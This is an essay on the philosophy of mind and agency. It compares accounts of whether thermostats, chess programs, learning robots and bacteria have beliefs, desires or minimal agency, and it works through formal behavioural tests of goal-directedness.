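Dennett initially grants the thermostat more beliefs than McCarthy does, about half a dozen, including beliefs about whether the boiler is on. He then argues that these beliefs have little content, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a pump, or the speed of a train if we connected it differently. Strictly, we can say only that it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F.

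A thermostat is like McCarthy's very short cryptogram, which has more than one solution. Its behavior fits the beliefs "the room is too cold", "the tank is too empty" and "the train is too slow" equally well. Its belief is about a particular room and boiler only because somebody has put the thermostat in that room and wired it to that boiler.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. We give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. We teach it some geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. We also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the draught-proofing.

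Each addition makes it harder to give the device a different job. The simple mechanism could control the water level in a tank as well as the temperature of a room, but the improved one looks for shivering people and stores information about winters in Winnipeg, which would be useless for controlling a water level. The additions also give each internal state more causes and effects. The device can now infer that it is cold from several kinds of evidence and use that conclusion to decide how much fuel to buy. Eventually only one interpretation will work in practice, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

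He adds that, in principle, interpretation never narrows to a single possibility. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours down to the scuffs on your neighbour's shoes. If someone switched you with your double while you slept, neither you nor anyone else would notice. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar, rather than its twin, because of where you live. In this respect you are like the thermostat, though far fewer substitutions would fool you.

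Having only one possible job is not enough for belief. A lock that only one key will open fits almost nowhere else, but it has no beliefs about the key. Dennett can explain this because he requires the device and its surroundings to constrain each other. If we move a rich system somewhere new, it detects the difference and changes its state to suit the new place, but a lock does not change when we move it to another door.

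According to Dennett, no single improvement turns a device that represents nothing into one that represents the world. A simple thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, better thermostats have more demanding ones, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and people's are more demanding again. He grants that the differences are huge and that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside.

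The lack of a sharp boundary does not show that the thermostat has beliefs. Night turns into day without any exact moment of change, but midnight is clearly night. Someone can agree with Dennett that belief comes in degrees and still hold that the thermostat has none.

### The unity condition

Bennett accepts that there is a real analogy between a thermostat and a thinking animal. We might say that the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm it. Bennett even grants the thermostat the bare structure of intentionality, which is to do one thing because one wants another and thinks the first will bring it about. But he thinks we need a reason to explain anything in this way when a physical explanation would be deeper and more precise.

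His reason is that beliefs and desires can unify events that otherwise have nothing in common. He therefore sets a unity condition, under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify behaviour that no single simpler description covers.

Bennett describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food, but one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so we don't need a desire for food to explain its behavior. A different animal might respond to many different smells and sounds, and get food by many different movements. The pattern in its behavior is that when it can do something to get food, it usually makes a movement that succeeds. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food, so we are entitled to say that the animal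 wants food. We can also make a new kind of prediction, such as that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*.

The thermostat is like the sea creature in that, as Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a single mechanism explains all the behaviour we might want to describe in terms of goals. We can say when the thermostat's switch closes instead of saying that it does what it can to keep the room near a certain temperature. If it is set to 20 degrees, the rule "on at 19, off at 21" describes all its behaviour, and adding three beliefs and a goal doesn't help us predict anything more.

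McCarthy noticed that the beliefs we ascribe to thermostats stay the same while the mechanisms vary. A coil and a computer chip have little in common physically, but we ascribe to both devices the belief that the room is too cold. A description from the design stance unifies them equally well, so this similarity doesn't favor ascribing beliefs. The rule for when the heating comes on is also the same for both devices, and it doesn't mention beliefs.

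Dennett's own account of patterns also seems to favour Bennett. Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything new, and much the same is true of the thermostat once we know its two switching temperatures. He can reply that the thermostat at least does something, and that its few beliefs are a poor but genuine case of the pattern. Bennett thinks Dennett often relies on something like the unity condition without adopting it as a principle, and that adopting it would have kept him from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

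A machine could meet this condition as well as an animal could, because the condition concerns the complexity of a thing's behaviour. It is also a matter of degree, so Bennett sets no exact number of stimuli and responses at which beliefs begin, but he denies that one of each could ever be enough.

### Davidson on having one belief

Bennett asks how varied a creature's behaviour is, while Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), asks how many other beliefs it has. Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

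The oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree, and finds it hard to make sense of the question, although for a person this would be a different belief from the belief that the cat climbed the oak. He also doubts that the dog can think of the oak as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. The dog doesn't need any particular one of these beliefs, but without a good number of them there is no reason to say that its belief is about trees.

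Any belief depends on other beliefs, so nothing can have just one. A thermostat credited with three beliefs but no idea what a room is would therefore have no beliefs at all. Davidson applied this reasoning to computers in *Turing's Test* (1990) and its companion piece, *Representation and Interpretation*. A computer may represent the information that a certain flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30, and report it to us, but it does not have or know that information if it has no idea what a flight is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week.

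Desires also depend on other attitudes. Davidson thought that we speak metaphorically when we say that computers play chess. To play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires some general grasp of games and rules. Ordinary desires also weaken after repeated frustration and compete with other desires, whereas a chess program with a single aim has no other aims to compete with it.

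Davidson made a further and more controversial demand, for language. His argument has two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson supports the first step by considering surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised, which for him means that I come to believe my earlier belief was false. He holds that anything with beliefs must be open to such surprises. For the second step, he suggests that we get the idea of an objective truth, which our beliefs may fail to match, by talking with others about a world we share. He admits that he does not know how to prove this, but says he cannot see where else the idea might come from.

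The first step is also open to doubt, because a creature could replace one belief with another without ever thinking about the belief it had dropped. Davidson would say that the creature was only startled, but then he needs to explain why being startled in this way, and acting differently afterwards, is not enough to show that it believed something.

The obvious objection to Davidson is that ascribing beliefs to animals works so well. He agrees that it does, and that we often have no better way to explain what they do, but he argues that a useful ascription can still be false. Somebody who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This observer would be justified but wrong, because, according to Davidson, the desire belonged to the missile's designers. We can't explain an animal's behaviour by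 a designer's desires, so the example doesn't show that our ascriptions to dogs are false.

Strasser and Wilby raise two more objections in *The AI-Stance* (2023). Infants and some animals have social abilities that strongly suggest they can act jointly with others, although they lack the conceptual resources Davidson requires. His sharp divide would also imply a sudden leap from having no beliefs to having a whole system of them, both in evolution and in every childhood, but the change seems gradual. Davidson could describe the infants' abilities as something short of belief, so the second objection is harder for him to answer. He partly answered it in *Turing's Test*, where he wrote that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child.

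If we set aside the demand for language, Davidson and Dennett agree that a state gets a definite content from its connections with many others, which is why Dennett's improved thermostat can have beliefs about heat. They disagree about whether to call states with few such connections beliefs, and Davidson has the better case if "belief" is to mean what it means when we talk about Jay.

### Four devices compared

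On the standard theory, an agent must have a state that represents how things are and a state that represents a goal. Together, these states must make the agent's behaviour reasonable, and they must cause it in the right way. We can apply these conditions to four devices.

The thermostat's coil and lever are candidates for the first two items. The coil can even misrepresent the room's temperature. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot. The thermostat also meets the causal requirement. McCarthy calls an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. A thermostat that turned on the heating in a room at 18 degrees would have left it off if somebody had turned the lever to 10.

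The thermostat fits Davidson's example poorly. His man believes that flipping the switch will produce light, but nothing in the thermostat stores the belief that the heating warms the room. That connection exists only in the wiring. If an electrician wired the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would respond to a cold room by cooling it further and would never detect the error.

The second device is the better controller that McCarthy wished for after his valve stuck. It would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they had not. His family dealt with the stuck valve by turning everything off until the whole house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The old system could physically have done the same, but it lacked "the knowledge or the will". Suppose that the new controller has a sensor in the pipe. It signals the valve to close, detects that water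 is still flowing, records that the valve is not working, and turns off the furnace instead. This record can be false, since the sensor may be broken, and it combines with the goal to select another way of cooling the house. The controller therefore has a simple version of what the thermostat lacks. It also registers a mismatch between what it expected and what it found, though Davidson would deny that it is surprised, because it has no concept of truth.

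A chess program meets the third item more fully. It stores the position, works out what would follow from each move, and scores the results, so it has a state corresponding to the belief that taking the knight will lose the rook. Its scoring system is the best candidate for a goal. McCarthy thought Dennett had been too generous to the chess programs of the 1970s. They had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which explained many of their weaknesses.

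The fourth device is a robot that receives a reward when it reaches its charger and learns by the same method as the system in the coin-and-chest game. It is weakest on the second item, because it stores estimates of the reward each movement will lead to but no state that represents being at the charger as its goal. If somebody moves the charger to the kitchen, the robot will keep going to the old place until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its estimates, whereas a thermostat adjusts as soon as somebody moves its lever.

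The next table shows whether these devices have beliefs and desires according to each account. An asterisk marks a verdict the philosopher states. The other verdicts are inferences from the account.

| Account | Thermostat | Controller that checks its results | Chess program | Robot that learns from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure instrumentalism | Yes, for anyone it helps, though few people need it | Yes, since it helps to find faults | Yes, since it helps to predict moves | Yes, since it helps to predict routes |
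| Mild realism (Dennett) | Yes,* with almost no content | Yes,* with a little more content | Yes,* since the stance predicts its moves | Yes, since the stance predicts its routes |
| Unity condition (Bennett) | No,* since one mechanism covers all it does | Probably not, since a few rules cover all it does | Probably, since what unites its moves is that they help it to win | Yes, if it reaches the charger in many different ways |
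| Dretske | No, since its states got their role from engineers | No, for the same reason | No, if programmers wrote its rules | Yes, since its states got their role from learning |
| Fodor | No,* since it responds only to temperature, which figures in laws | No, since temperature and flow both figure in laws | Perhaps, since it has structured symbols, but their link to the world is weak | Doubtful, since its estimates do not combine as symbols do |
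| Searle | No,* since we only talk as if it had beliefs | No, since running a program is not enough | No, since its symbols mean something only to people | No, since sensors and rewards only supply more symbols |

Davidson would answer no in all four cases, because none of the devices has the general knowledge that a single belief requires. He did not object to machines as such, and wrote that learning Dennett was made of silicon chips would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he agreed with Dretske that history matters, and held that an artefact can think only if it has learned from its dealings with the world.

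Some of the inferred verdicts could go the other way. A critic of Bennett might say that a chess program also has a single mechanism, the procedure that searches for moves and scores them. But that procedure does not link one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, and it is hard to explain why it picks the moves it does without mentioning that they help to win. Dretske's verdict depends on the program. Some of the strongest chess programs learned by playing against themselves, and he would have to treat those more like the robot.

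Dretske himself used the thermostat to show how beliefs and desires work together. As *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, one part of the thermostat registers the temperature, but this reading turns on the furnace only if the temperature is below the desired level. He gave this example alongside that of a rat that has learned to press a bar. Their parts are arranged similarly, but the rat's arrangement came from its own experience, while an engineer produced the thermostat's.

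The devices in the table rank differently on different accounts. Dretske prefers the robot to the chess program because the robot has learned, while Fodor has more reason to favor the chess program because of its symbols. On the standard theory's second item, the thermostat with its lever does better than the robot. A change that brings a machine closer to belief on one account may therefore not do so on another, which is easy to miss in Dennett's picture of a gradual climb from thermostats to people. To turn a thermostat into a believer, an engineer would have to choose between giving it more ways to warm the room, as Bennett's condition suggests, and letting it learn, as Dretske's suggests, but Searle would not count it as a believer whatever program she wrote.

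## Agency without beliefs and desires

A thermostat that has no beliefs might still be a simpler kind of agent, and bacteria make this plausible. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, and it seems natural to call this something the bacterium does. But it responds only to the concentration of a chemical, much as Fodor's paramecium responds only to the intensity of light, so on his account it represents nothing and has no beliefs or desires.

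### Is the standard theory too demanding?

The standard theory explains agency by beliefs, desires and intentions, so it seems to exclude bacteria. Some critics think it also misdescribes people. Someone driving a familiar route or improvising jazz responds skilfully to each moment without deliberating. These critics argue that having a belief and a desire for every small movement would overload the mind with very specific representations, and that the person's dispositions and the situation explain the movements well enough. The most radical of them explain everything people do this way.

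Defenders have several answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The theory never required the driver to think consciously about each movement. The driver's intentions can automatically set off learned patterns of movement that take care of the details. The driver is also usually going somewhere, so a full explanation of the journey has to mention a goal. The radical view has particular trouble with planning. It is hard to see how a person could save for a retirement decades away without representing it.

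These answers do not work for bacteria, which have no plans. Defenders can restrict the theory to intentional agency. This is a small concession, but it leaves open what simpler kinds of agency are and whether machines have any of them.

### Three conditions for minimal agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set out to define the simplest kind of agency. They complain that most definitions of "agent" rely on words such as "perceiving", "acting" and "goal", which need explaining just as much as "agent" does. On their account, an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its activity, and regulate this activity by a norm of its own.

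The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them one thing. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this problem because its chemical reactions build and repair the membrane that contains them.

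The authors call the requirement to be the source of activity "interactional asymmetry". One could try to define it by asking who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and supplies very little. Measuring which side has more influence on the other does not work well either, because somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. In slightly simplified notation:

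d*S*/d*t* = F(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = G(*S*, *E*, *Q*)

Δ*p* = H(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* describe influence in both directions, so they don't single out an agent. The equation for *p* adds that, at certain times, the system's state changes one of the conditions in *Q*. The diver's leg muscles end the contact with the cliff, which creates the conditions for free fall. The paper acknowledges that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable, so this part of the definition still depends somewhat on an observer.

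The remaining condition is normativity, which requires that the system can succeed or fail in what it does. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors are not actions, because the person does not succeed or fail at anything by having them. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, whereas an animal can fail to find food. The norm must also belong to the system itself, not just to someone judging it. A living thing has norms of its own because it will die unless it keeps doing certain things.

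The first five verdicts in this table are the authors' own, and the last two apply their conditions to machines:

| System | Distinct individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
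| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Only loosely | No | No |
| Mobile robot | No | Only loosely | No | No |

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a single kind of organisation can meet all three conditions: a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. Such a system is an agent if it also alters its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going. A candle flame comes close, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to get more wax when the candle runs low.

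### The bacterium, the thermostat and the robot

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella. Turning them one way drives it forwards, and turning them the other way makes it tumble and change direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so it tends to end up where there is more food. It detects only whether the concentration is going up or down, and has no map. It changes what it will meet next by changing how its flagella turn, and the food it finds sustains the reactions that make it an individual. It therefore has the goal of staying in existence without representing that goal.

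A thermostat's coil, magnet and contacts do not produce or maintain each other. The coil would last just as long outside the thermostat. The thermostat changes the flow of heat into the room, but whoever set the lever chose the norm of 20 degrees, and a cold room does not harm the thermostat.

A mobile robot that looks for its charger seems a better candidate, because it will stop moving if it doesn't find it, but it still differs from a starving bacterium. The robot keeps its structure when its battery is flat and can be recharged a year later, while the bacterium loses the organisation that made it an individual. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that when a self-driving car changes its route to refuel, its AI system is preserving the car and not itself. This argument is weak, because we could treat the whole car as the possible agent. A better argument is that refuelling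 does not rebuild any part of the car, whereas a bacterium uses its food to build more of itself.

A bacterium therefore passes the test, but a sophisticated robot does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that artificial systems are not capable even of minimal agency, because they lack metabolic self-maintenance. That conclusion is stronger than the definition supports. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes that sustain each other could also be patterns of brain activity or habits. A robot might have habits that fade without use, and might regulate its behaviour to keep them. Being artificial doesn't in itself rule out agency either. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, which are very simple cell-like systems, up to human autonomy, and researchers can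 make protocells in a laboratory.

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems already meet all three conditions: their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and they have goals such as minimising error. But Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. They object both because the goal has a designer and because the system's continued existence doesn't depend on meeting it. A program with a large error can keep running, whereas a bacterium that finds no food dies.

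### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, were interested in software that can do good or harm, and wanted to call it an agent without first settling whether it has a mind. They count a system as an agent if it is:

- **interactive**, which means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- **autonomous**, which means that it can also change its state without a stimulus;
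- **adaptable**, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to record. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has about 300 matchboxes, one for each position that might come up, filled with coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that were picked, and after a draw or a win, the operator adds more beads of the same colours.

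Suppose that a box holds four beads for each of three moves, so each move has a 33 per cent chance. If Menace makes one of these moves and loses, the chance of that move next time falls to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent. If Menace wins, the operator puts the bead back with three more, and the chance rises to 7 in 15, or 47 per cent. After enough games, Menace stops losing. Whether it is an agent depends on what we record:

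| What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves in a single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games and the contents of the boxes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An observer who sees only the games finds that Menace's way of choosing moves changes, while one who can also see into the boxes finds that the rules stay the same and only the number of beads changes. Floridi and Sanders think a level of abstraction that hides the inner workings is appropriate for most modern software, because users cannot see the code.

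The household thermostat is interactive, but it switches only in response to the temperature or the lever, and its rule never changes. Floridi and Sanders also imagine a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature. It would still not be an agent unless it could act without a stimulus and revise its own criteria for operating. A mobile robot with a fixed program is not an agent because it cannot adapt. The robot that learns the way to its charger is an agent, provided it can start moving without a stimulus and the observer does not record its stored estimates. A bacterium can also be an agent, at a level that leaves out its chemistry, since it sometimes tumbles without a stimulus and gradually stops responding to a steady concentration. The two accounts therefore agree about the bacterium and the thermostat but disagree about the robot that learns.

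At a detailed enough level, people would also fail this test. If somebody could record the complete state of a person's brain, learning might look like a change of state under fixed physical laws. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they hold that agency is always relative to a level of abstraction and that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. But a person still acts on purpose even when a neuroscientist describes their brain in more detail. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility.

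Figà-Talamanca argues that the criteria also count too many things as agents. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. An arm can respond to touch and chemicals without instructions from the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is cut off. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the arm determines where to bend. The arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but the agent is the octopus. We can describe the movement as fetching food only because the octopus eats. Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are in the same position, since a route planner contributes to driving only because somebody wants to go somewhere.

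The comparison fits a route planner better than a robot that finds its own charger, because we could understand the robot's behaviour without knowing about any user. But the comparison does show that something can meet all three criteria and still be only part of an agent.

### Between tools and full agents

Strasser and Wilby think that some machines are more than tools but less than full agents. Their main concern is joint action, as when a person and a robot carry a table together. Philosophers usually require both partners to meet the same demanding conditions. Strasser and Wilby allow an asymmetry, in which the person has full intentional agency and the machine has only a minimal kind. Their candidates for minimal agency are machines that learn from experience, act with some independence and respond to social cues.

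Strasser and Wilby argue that neither the design stance nor the intentional stance suits such a machine. The design stance overlooks its rational behaviour within the domain its designers had in mind, while the intentional stance wrongly implies that it will behave rationally elsewhere. The intentional stance may also encourage people to treat the machine as morally responsible. They therefore propose an "AI-stance" between the two. This third stance is probably unnecessary, since Dennett could already credit a chess computer with beliefs about chess and nothing else. He also kept moral judgements for a separate "personal stance", as Strasser and Wilby acknowledge.

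Longin proposes a scale from minimal agency to the standard theory's intentional agency. In the middle is the "minimal theory of mind", an account of how young children and other primates can keep track of what others believe without having a full concept of belief. On this account, an individual that encounters an object registers the object's location and then acts as if it is still there, even if somebody has moved it. A robot that records its charger's location and returns there after someone has moved the charger fits this account.

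Longin hopes to explain such behaviour without mental representations. But a registration stands for where something is and can be out of date, so it is a simple representation. Agents in the middle of the scale therefore have a modest version of the states that minimal agency was supposed to do without. Strasser and Wilby are more open about this, since the approaches they build on allow a creature to have states with content that are not part of a rich network of beliefs.

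### A different answer or a different question

Floridi and Sanders deliberately set aside the question of whether a machine can do things on purpose, for reasons it has. They imagine a person and a program that both treat hospital patients, and an observer who cannot tell from their behaviour which is which. If one of them kills a patient, they count that one as the source of a harmful action, whether or not it has a mind. They treat the question of who is responsible separately. A realist can accept all of this and still deny that the program acted for a reason.

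Some philosophers would use the word "agent" more narrowly. Floridi has since described systems like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. In response, van Lier proposes in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that the term be reserved for systems that things can be "up to". Figà-Talamanca thinks a special artificial kind of agency would stretch the concept too far, and suggests calling AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". These are parts of our environment that help us do things and can change their own behaviour, so it is sometimes hard to say whose action the result was.

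Strasser and Wilby keep the idea that an agent has states with content, and ask how few of these states a partner in joint action needs. A realist could accept their minimal agents as very simple intentional agents, if the machines really have such states.

Barandiaran and colleagues pose a more direct challenge to the standard theory, because they present their conditions as necessary for agency of any kind. If they are right, a machine's beliefs and desires could cause its behaviour in the right way without the machine being an agent. To test this, suppose that Dennett's survival robot does nothing to maintain or repair itself beyond recharging. The fact that its parts would survive if somebody switched it off would be an odd reason to deny that it really plans.

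A defender might answer that the plans are not the robot's own, because nothing is at stake for it. But people do many things on purpose that have nothing to do with survival, such as solving crosswords, and some knowingly give up their lives. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this, because they accept that norms can come from habits and culture as well as metabolism. But if a person's norms can have so little to do with staying alive, it is less clear why the robot's lasting goals could not give it norms too.

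## Measuring agency from behaviour

An observer who wants to know whether a robot has goals can usually see only what it does. Dennett required the intentional stance to predict a believer's behaviour "reliably and voluminously", but he did not quantify either term or give a baseline that the predictions had to beat. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since proposed exact tests, which have to specify both the thresholds and the baseline.

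### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by naming something it is trying to maximise and working out which outputs would do that. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent. Although it only reacts to the current position, writing out the rule it follows would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is borderline, because the device description, "heat when the room is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near the setting", are about equally simple.

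If we think at the outset that a system is as likely to be an agent as a device, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that an agent would have behaved as the system did, averaged over the goals the agent might have. M_d is the probability that a device would have done so, averaged over the rules the device might follow. If we start with a probability *p* that the system is an agent, we multiply M_g by *p* and M_d by 1 − *p*.

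Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent wants one of the four balloons and takes a shortest route to it, apart from occasional errors.

Suppose the triangle makes six moves along a winding corridor. Each time, the triangle is in a context it has not met before, and its move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon and a bad one for reaching the other balloons.

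1. **As a device.** Nothing favours one rule over another in advance, so each move has a probability of 1/4. All six together have a probability of (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024.
2. **As an agent.** There is a 1/4 chance that the goal is the red balloon. If every rate of error is equally likely, the probability of six moves without an error is 1/7. Multiplying these gives 1/28, or about 0.036, and the other goals add almost nothing.
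3. **Together.** The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.00024), or about 99 per cent.

The goal explanation does better because it predicts moves in new contexts, whereas a device's rule has to be fitted to each response separately. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially thought that only one system in a thousand was an agent would put the probability of agency at 13 per cent after the same six moves.

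The next table gives some results from the grid. The scores are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Over 99.9% |
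| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The test always returns one of the two descriptions, even when both predict poorly, as they do for the random triangle. Classifying the triangle as a "device" therefore does not mean that anyone has found a mechanism.

The result also depends on which rules a device may follow. If any program is allowed, one such program computes the shortest route to the red balloon, and this "device" predicts everything the agent description does. Its only disadvantage is the extra length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time they spend planning. They therefore suggest penalising agents too. They accept that the answer depends on such choices and call it a subjective probability.

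### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypothesis that a system has a goal with chance, rather than with a rule. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict the system's choices if we suppose that it has a goal than if we guess at random.

The main example in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. We should not expect a mouse that wants cheese to get it every time, so we consider model mice with every rate of success, each behaving as randomly as that rate allows. The model that best predicts the real mouse also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability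 it gives to the real mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, the average is log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69.

The general definition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

MEG_U(π) = max over *m* in M_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log *m*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

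- π is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to make each choice in each situation.
- U is the utility function, which says how good each outcome would be for the supposed goal.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the system's decisions.
- Pa_D stands for the facts that directly influence the decision, such as where the cheese is.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so a random guess gives each option a probability of 1/|dom(D)|.
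- M_U contains the most random policies for each average utility that the system could achieve. "Entropy" is the technical term for this randomness. Each *m* is one of these policies, and "max" picks the one that predicts best.
- E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Where there is only one decision, *d*, in a situation *s*, the policies in M_U have this form:

*m*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β E[U | *d′*, *s*])

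E[U | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of *d* given *s*, and the sum runs over all the options *d′*. β measures how rational the system is. When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes more certain to choose the best option. For our mouse, β is log 2.

When we don't know what a system's goal might be, as is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. For the mouse there are effectively three, since it can want cheese, want to avoid it, or be indifferent. In larger problems they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

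Researchers also have to decide which facts the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score, because we can suppose it wants to act exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

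"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. On 30 per cent of moves, wind blows the agent one extra square up. One experiment made the agent act at random more and more often. Its MEG score for CliffWorld's actual reward fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01, and its score for the best utility function found fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

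In the other experiment the agent's policy was always optimal, but the researchers made its task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. That is why the scores in the middle column mostly fall. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and aiming at just those squares is as hard as before. The top row shows the weakness of the search. The actual reward is itself a utility function, so the best utility function should score at least 37.8, but the one the network found scored only 34.3.

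### The thermostat's score

A thermostat, for example, detects whether a room is too cold or too warm and turns the heating on or off. The utility is 1 if this moves the room towards the setting and 0 if it doesn't. The thermostat always moves the room towards the setting, so we can predict its action with certainty from the goal, and its MEG is log 1 − log ½, or 0.69.

MEG therefore does not exclude the thermostat. Its score of 0.69 is low only because a single choice between two options provides little evidence. No system could score higher on such a choice, and the perfect mouse scores the same. Scores also add up over decisions, so a thermostat that takes a reading every ten minutes would make 144 decisions a day and score about 100, well above the best agent in CliffWorld.

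Changing the thermostat shows what the measure responds to:

| Thermostat | MEG per decision |
|---|---|
| Always switches correctly | 0.69 |
| Switches correctly nine times in ten | 0.37 |
| Switches at random | 0 |
| Switches correctly, but somebody has cut the wires to the heating | 0 |
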